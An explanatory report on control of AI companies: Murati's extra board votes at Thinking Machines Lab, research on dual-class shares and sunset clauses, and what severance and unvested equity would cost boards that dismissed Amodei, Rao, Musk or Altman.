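A founder can also control a company through extra votes as a director. Mira Murati, OpenAI's interim chief executive for a weekend in November 2023, later founded the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. In May 2025, Fortune (2025) described a planned $2 billion investment, first reported by The Information, that would give Murati one more board vote than all the other directors combined. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz was leading the deal, which valued the seven-month-old company at $10 billion.

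Section 141(d) of Delaware's corporation law allows a company's charter to give one director more votes than the others. On a board of five, Murati would have five votes and the other four directors would have four in total. Adding directors would not help her opponents, because her votes would increase with theirs.

Murati could therefore vote down her own dismissal, unless the charter or bylaws barred her from voting on it. Under Delaware's default rule, a quorum would also require a majority of the directors' votes, so the other directors could not hold a valid meeting without her. Dario Amodei's former tie-breaking vote at Anthropic was much weaker, because it mattered only when the board was evenly split.

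The extra votes protect Murati from the other directors but not from stockholders, who could remove her from the board. According to Wikipedia, the founding shareholders have 100 times the votes of regular shareholders, so outside investors would find it difficult to remove her. But Murati may not control all the founders' votes. If other founders kept their shares and special votes after leaving the company, their votes could affect the outcome of a dispute with her.

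It is unclear whether the arrangement is still in force. Wikipedia's *Thinking Machines Lab*, in a version written after October 2025, describes Murati's deciding vote as current, but this is weak evidence. New investors could have asked for different terms since then.

Board votes also cannot make employees stay. Kahn and Goldman (2026) reported in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* that several important employees left Thinking Machines Lab for OpenAI within about a week in January 2026. OpenAI's directors faced the threat of a far larger departure in 2023 and gave way. Murati could keep her job through such a crisis but might be left running a much weaker company.

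### What the evidence on founder control measures

Shares with unequal votes used to be rare among technology companies. When Google listed in 2004, only three of that year's 61 technology listings had more than one class of stock, according to Ritter (2026), *Initial Public Offerings*. Six of 40 did in 2012, the year Facebook listed, and 56 of 121 did in 2021. Among all American listings in 2025, 37 of 90 companies had more than one class, compared with about one in ten since 1980.

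Dual-class companies have had better returns in technology, but almost no such advantage in other industries. Ritter measures what an investor would have earned by buying at the end of the first day of trading and holding for three years, or until the shares stopped trading. For the newest companies, the period ends in December 2025. He compares each company with an established one of similar size and price relative to accounting value.

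| Listings from 1980 to 2024 | Number | Average return | Compared with similar companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, more than one class | 309 | 42.7% | 18.6 points better |
| Technology, one class | 3,025 | 19.7% | 2.4 points worse |
| Other industries, more than one class | 615 | 22.9% | 12.1 points worse |
| Other industries, one class | 5,304 | 17.0% | 13.8 points worse |

Half of the dual-class technology listings since 1980 took place in 2015 or later, compared with about 8% of the single-class ones. Ritter's comparison with similar companies over the same dates partly corrects for this difference in timing, but some of the gap could still reflect when the companies listed rather than how they divided the votes.

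Three-year returns are also little help in judging a founder who has been in charge for much longer. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, by Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste, compared the market values of dual-class and similar single-class companies as they aged. It found that investors valued dual-class companies more highly at first, but that this advantage faded over the following years. The gap between the controlling holders' votes and their financial stakes tended to widen as the companies got older.

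In 2018 Robert Jackson, then a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, compared dual-class companies whose special voting rights would expire with those whose rights were permanent. The two groups had similar values when they listed, but several years later investors valued the companies with permanent control much less. Founders who accept a time limit may differ in other ways from those who refuse one, so the limit did not necessarily cause the difference.

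None of these studies measures whether a board can stop a chief executive from taking dangerous risks with AI. A company can earn excellent returns for years while running a small risk of disaster, and much of the harm from a disaster might fall on people who own no shares. A board that delayed a profitable but unsafe model could be doing its job well while reducing the company's returns.

### Should special votes expire?

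The argument for a sunset is that investors agree to a founder's control in circumstances that may change. The founder may become less suited to the job, sell most of their shares or leave the votes to heirs. NorthStar also blames Zuckerberg's control for a series of failures at Meta, including large regulatory fines and a privacy lawsuit against directors and executives that ended in a $190 million settlement. Ordinary stockholders can sue after such failures but don't have enough votes to remove the people responsible.

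Founders reply that they need the votes to invest for the long term. In a 2004 letter, Page and Brin told Google's first public investors that its structure was "designed for stability over long time horizons". Alphabet still quotes that letter and credits the structure with helping it pursue AI. Meta's board makes a similar case and adds that various studies have found unequal voting rights do not hinder performance.

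In October 2025, Meta lost $214 billion of market value as investors worried about its spending on AI. NorthStar lists this among the company's governance failures. A defender of Zuckerberg could answer that a founder needs protection most when investors object to a long-term project. The fall in the share price cannot show who is right, because the spending may take years to pay off, if it ever does.

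A sunset's effect also depends heavily on what triggers it. The table shows how three common kinds would apply to Meta and Alphabet, although neither company has adopted one.

| If special votes ended | Meta | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Seven years after listing | They would have ended in 2019 | They would have ended in 2011 |
| When the founders stopped running the company | Still in force | They would have ended when Page and Brin stepped down |
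| When a founder owned less than 10% of the voting shares | Still in force | Page and Brin would both be below the limit |

Only the first kind would have ended Zuckerberg's control. Anthropic's sunset is closer to the second, since it depends on how many founders remain. That kind of rule doesn't help investors remove a founder who stays, and it gives the founder another reason not to leave.

With a fixed date, founders could lose control in the middle of a project that needs several more years, and investors who want a quick sale could wait for the date. The Council of Institutional Investors' proposal to SpaceX deals with this by letting each class of stock vote on extending the special votes. A founder whom investors trust could then keep control, but the 2026 votes suggest that Zuckerberg, Page and Brin would probably lose it.

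## Severance, shares and pay: what a dismissal costs

A contract seldom stops a board from dismissing a chief executive, but it can require the company to pay afterwards. If the payment is large enough, directors may keep someone they would otherwise replace. Anthropic and SpaceX have promised their chief executives little or no payment if they are dismissed. Both men have most of their wealth in shares they already own and would keep after a dismissal.

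### How severance works

Executive contracts usually classify departures by reason. "Cause" means serious misconduct, such as fraud, a felony conviction or a wilful refusal to do the job. An executive dismissed for cause normally gets only the wages already earned.

A "good reason" clause lets executives resign and collect the same severance as if they had been dismissed when the company cuts their pay, strips them of their main duties or moves the job to another city. This keeps the company from avoiding severance by pushing them out without a formal dismissal. They usually have to complain in writing first, and the company then has about a month to undo the change.

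Most of the money is usually in shares that the executive has not yet earned. Companies grant shares, or options to buy shares at a fixed price, that the holder earns in stages by staying (vesting), and anyone who leaves early loses the rest. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned over the dangers of AI in September 2026, told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before his equity would have vested. Some severance contracts speed up vesting so that a dismissed executive keeps shares they would otherwise lose.

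A change of control, typically a merger or the purchase of more than half the votes, can trigger payment in two ways. With a single trigger, the company pays when control changes. With a double trigger, it pays only if it also dismisses the executive around the time of the deal.

In a hypothetical example, a chief executive earns $1 million a year and owns a million vested shares worth $100 each. Another 300,000 shares will vest over the next three years, 100,000 a year. If the company dismisses the executive without cause, the contract provides a year's salary and an extra year of vesting. It also has a double trigger, which vests all the remaining shares if that dismissal follows a takeover.

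| What happens | Salary paid | Faster vesting | Total | Unvested shares lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal for cause | $0 | $0 | $0 | $30 million |
| Dismissal without cause, or resignation for good reason | $1 million | $10 million | $11 million | $20 million |
| Takeover, and the executive stays | $0 | $0 | $0 | None |
| Dismissal without cause after a takeover | $1 million | $30 million | $31 million | None |

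With a single trigger, the takeover would cost $30 million even if the executive stayed. In every case the executive keeps the million vested shares, worth $100 million.

A board can save $11 million here by finding cause, but it may have to prove the misconduct in court. Many boards prefer to pay, usually in return for a signed promise not to sue. Boards commonly justify severance terms by saying that the financial security they offer executives is also in the stockholders' interest, as the board of the construction software company Procore does in its *Executive Severance Agreement*.

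### Anthropic: two years' salary

Until 2026, Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, was the only senior executive at Anthropic with severance protection. Financial Express, citing the prospectus, reports that Rao, Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei signed new severance agreements in October 2026, weeks before the listing. The table compares these agreements with what is known about SpaceX and OpenAI.

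| Executive | Cash on dismissal without cause | Unvested shares | Extra protection after a change of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei | 24 months' salary, about $2.8 million each | 12 more months vest | None |
| Krishna Rao | 12 months' salary, $1.25 million | 12 more months vest | Everything can vest if the company dismisses him around a deal |
| Elon Musk and SpaceX's other named executives | None | Lost | None |
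| Sam Altman | Not public | Not public | Not public |

The Anthropic executives get the same terms, plus a year of health coverage payments, if they resign for good reason. The extra vesting applies only to awards that depend on time served. Anthropic does not use fixed-term employment contracts, so the board would not have to pay out the rest of a term.

For Amodei, the extra vesting is worth far more than the cash. He received 1,717,000 stock units in June 2025, which vest over about three years. In 2026 he received another 2.9 million units and options on 1.4 million shares at $17.66. Astera's *Сооснователи Anthropic планируют продать часть акций при выходе на биржу*, a Russian report, gives a price range of $70 to $78 a share for the listing. If the 2026 awards vest evenly over four years, twelve months of vesting would be worth roughly $115 million at the midpoint of $74. Including the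 cash, dismissing Amodei without cause would cost about $120 million.

Dismissing Rao could cost more. The prospectus valued his change-of-control protection at $134 million at the end of 2025, using a share price of $17.66. Fewer of his options are unvested now, but the shares are worth much more. In late November 2026, about five million options from his 2024 hiring grant were still unvested, and at $74 a share they would bring a gain of about $360 million. However, the protection requires a change of control, which is unlikely while the founders have most of the general votes. It generally also requires a dismissal, though his awards can vest without one if a deal would cancel them without compensation.

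Under the usual definitions, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could replace directors without triggering any of these payments. Replacing a director does not dismiss an executive, and few contracts would treat new directors as good reason to resign. Many contracts do count replacing most of the board as a change of control, unless the old directors approved the new ones. But the trustees can replace only three of Anthropic's seven directors without the nominating committee's consent. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists severance among the contracts that Anthropic published with its prospectus, so stockholders can check the exact definitions.

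The board might instead leave Amodei in office but take away his authority over releasing models. If that counted as a serious cut in his duties, he could resign for good reason and collect the same $120 million. But he might lose his vote in Founder LLC if he resigned, and that vote is worth more to him than the severance.

Dismissal could also affect votes on some shares that Amodei does not own. Rijo reports that two charities holding Anthropic shares have given the chief executive irrevocable proxies to vote them. Those votes would pass to his successor if the proxies name the office, but he would presumably keep them if the proxies name him personally.

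### SpaceX: no severance and a very large forfeit

SpaceX would owe Musk nothing if it dismissed him. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 1 June, discloses that none of its three named executives had an employment agreement or severance arrangement that pays on dismissal or a change of control. Their share awards have no such protection either, except that some stock units vest early if the holder dies. Two years' salary would have been trivial for Musk anyway, because SpaceX pays him $54,080 a year.

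If dismissed, Musk would lose two large awards of Class B shares. The first, from January 2026, is a billion shares in 15 equal parts. Each part vests only when SpaceX has reached a certain market value, from $500 billion up to $7.5 trillion, and has established a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars. The second, which replaced an award from xAI, is about 302 million shares in 12 parts. It depends on market values of up to $6.565 trillion and on data centres away from Earth that deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Could Earn $760 Billion From His SpaceX Pay Packages* (2026) values the two awards together at about $760 billion if SpaceX meets the highest targets.

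Both awards require Musk's "continued employment" until the board certifies that SpaceX has met the conditions. The prospectus lists no requirement that he remain chief executive. If he lost that title but stayed on as chief technical officer, he could apparently still earn the shares, unless the award agreements are stricter than the prospectus's summary.

Musk can already vote these shares, so if he lost them he would lose voting power as well as money. Based on the May 2026 figures, his share of the combined vote would fall from 85.1% to about 81.5%. He would still have about 92% of Class B, the class that must approve his removal.

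For SpaceX's other executives, unvested options are a reason to stay on good terms with Musk. Gwynne Shotwell, the president and a director, received options on 3.5 million shares at $42.40 in October 2025, none of which vest before 30 September 2027. At the listing price of $135, they would bring a gain of about $328 million. Musk has historically set her salary, and he controls who sits on the board. If Shotwell voted against him and then lost her job before the options vested, she would have no severance to make up for them.

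### OpenAI: little pay and no known stake

Altman had almost nothing to lose financially when OpenAI's board dismissed him in 2023. He had told a US Senate hearing that May that he owned no equity in OpenAI, and the nonprofit reported paying him $76,001 in its tax filing for 2023. Because he had no unvested stock, the directors could not use it to bargain with him. The employees waiting for the share sale, however, had large sums at risk.

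Altman received no stake in OpenAI Group when it restructured in October 2025. Any award since then, and any severance agreement, could remain undisclosed while the company is privately held, but a prospectus would have to describe both. If the board gave Altman shares that vest over several years, it could withhold the unvested shares if it dismissed him, which would give him a reason to ask for severance terms.

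### What boards and stockholders can change

A board can make future awards smaller or attach different conditions to them, but it usually cannot cancel a right it has already granted, because the award is a contract. SpaceX's equity plan, for example, requires the holder's consent for any change to an existing award that harms the holder. Directors can dismiss an executive before more shares vest, but some of those shares vest early if the contract speeds up vesting on dismissal.

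Stockholders of listed American companies get an advisory vote on executive pay at least once every three years. When they vote on a merger, they usually also vote on the payments it would trigger for executives. Neither vote binds the board. At Anthropic and SpaceX, the founders hold a majority of the votes and can decide the result.

Tax law discourages the largest takeover payments. If they reach three times an executive's average annual pay over the previous five years, the executive owes an extra 20% tax on everything above one year's average, and the company cannot deduct that part. Some companies promise to cover the executive's tax (a "gross-up"). Anthropic does not, so Rao would pay any such tax himself.

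Charities face stricter limits. If a public charity overpays an insider, that person must return the excess and pay a tax of 25% on it, or 200% if they fail to return it in time. The charity pays a separate 21% tax on annual pay above $1 million and on very large severance. These rules cover payments by the OpenAI Foundation. They also extend to companies that a charity controls, which usually means holding more than half of the stock by votes or value. It is less clear whether they cover OpenAI Group, because the Foundation appoints all of its directors but owned only 26% of the company at the restructuring.

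Listed companies must also have a policy for recovering pay after an accounting error. If a company corrects its accounts, it must take back any bonus or award from the previous three years that executives would not have earned on the corrected figures, even if they did nothing wrong. Anthropic and SpaceX both have such policies. The rule does not cover salary or shares that vest only with time, so it would not recover any of Amodei's severance. It could apply to Musk's awards, which depend partly on SpaceX's market value, if false accounts had pushed up the share price.

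### When courts cancel an award

Courts can sometimes cancel pay that a board has already granted, and the main recent example is Musk's 2018 award at Tesla. It gave him options in 12 parts, each for about 1% of Tesla's shares, which vested as the company met targets for growth in its market value and in its sales or profits. The options could be worth up to $55.8 billion. Stockholders approved the award in March 2018, when Musk owned about 22% of Tesla, and the company later met all the targets.

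In January 2024 Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick of the Delaware Court of Chancery cancelled the whole award in *Tornetta v. Musk*. Judges normally leave pay to the directors, but McCormick found that Musk had controlled Tesla for the purpose of this award, although he owned far less than half of the company. Tesla's directors therefore had to prove that both the process and the price were fair, and they failed to. The stockholders' approval did not count as fully informed, because the company had told them that the directors who negotiated with Musk were independent when those directors had close ties to him.

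Tesla stockholders approved the award again in June 2024. McCormick ruled that December that a vote held after the trial could not restore it.

On 19 December 2025, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed McCormick on the remedy and restored Musk's award. Cancelling the options would have left Musk unpaid for six years of work, and the court could not return both sides to where they were in 2018. The stockholder who sued won $1 in damages.

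After this ruling, courts will find it hard to cancel an award once the executive has done the work, even if directors approved it unfairly. A challenge is more likely to succeed in the first months, before the executive has earned much of the award. Delaware had also changed its law in March 2025, so a stockholder with less than a third of the votes generally no longer counts as controlling the company. Musk's 22% would not have been enough under that test.

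Musk clearly controls SpaceX, but the 3% ownership threshold in its bylaws would stop most stockholders from suing over his awards there. Two of the three expected members of SpaceX's new pay committee, Ira Ehrenpreis and Antonio Gracias, were on the Tesla committee that handled his 2018 award. McCormick's opinion describes a 15-year relationship between Musk and Ehrenpreis and more than 20 years of business dealings between Musk and Gracias. SpaceX considers Ehrenpreis independent under Nasdaq's rules but does not list Gracias as independent.

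### Does the cost stop boards from acting?

Amodei's severance is too small to deter Anthropic's board. Newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές* puts the company's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $33 billion. At that rate, Anthropic takes in the cash part of his severance in about half an hour. The company has about 17 billion shares, so a one-cent fall in the share price would cost stockholders $170 million, more than the cash and the extra vesting combined.

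Amodei's severance is also small compared with his shares. He held about 245 million shares, including some options, at the end of September, according to Financial Express, and planned to sell just over three million in the listing. At $74 a share, the rest would be worth about $18 billion. Even the fifth that he has not pledged to give away would be worth 30 times his severance. His pay for 2025 was $18 million, about a thousandth of the value of his holding and in the middle ranks for technology chiefs, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei made US$18 million in 2025*. The board therefore has little influence over him through pay. SpaceX's directors have even less over Musk, whose existing shares Fortune (2026) valued at about $825 billion in June.

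The damage to the business is a much better reason for directors to hesitate. Anthropic warns investors that the departure of senior people could weaken the culture it credits for its success, and its founders point out that all seven are still at the company. If a dismissed chief executive took other founders and researchers to a competitor, the company could lose many times what it would pay in severance.

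Employees who followed Amodei out would give up their unvested shares, as Coxon did. Rijo reports that those who joined a competitor would also lose their Class E stock, which gives them votes on overriding the Trust. They would therefore have more influence over a dispute if they stayed. A rival could compensate them for the shares, as Microsoft was ready to do for OpenAI's staff in 2023, but not for the votes.

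The people who would make the decision also have some money at stake. Anthropic's outside directors will receive $100,000 a year in cash and $325,000 in stock, so a fall in the share price would cost them a little. Trustees receive $400,000 a year, according to Financial Express, and would lose that income if stockholders overrode the Trust and replaced them.

Research on ordinary companies suggests that dismissals are rare more because directors are reluctant than because replacing a chief executive costs stockholders money. In *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (2010), the finance professor Lucian Taylor studied large American companies, whose boards dismissed only about 2% of chief executives a year. His model could explain so low a rate only if directors acted as if each replacement cost stockholders at least $200 million. He attributed most of that figure to directors' unwillingness to dismiss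 chief executives, not to real losses. The result depends on the model's assumptions about how quickly boards learn whether a chief executive is any good.

Companies may also end up paying more than their written contracts require. David Yermack's *Golden Handshakes* (2006) examined 179 chief executives who left Fortune 500 companies. More than half received severance, averaging $5.4 million. In most cases no contract required the payment, and the board decided on it when the executive left. SpaceX's directors could likewise offer severance to a departing executive who has no right to it.

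Severance can even make a dismissal easier. In a 2003 theoretical paper, *Entrenchment and Severance Pay in Optimal Governance Structures*, Andres Almazan and Javier Suarez argue that stockholders may benefit from promising severance to a chief executive who has some power to resist, because the money makes the executive more willing to leave. This could work for someone like Rao, who has large unvested awards and no founder's vote, but probably not for Amodei or Musk. Ordinary severance would mean little to either of them, and both would still have votes to use against the board.
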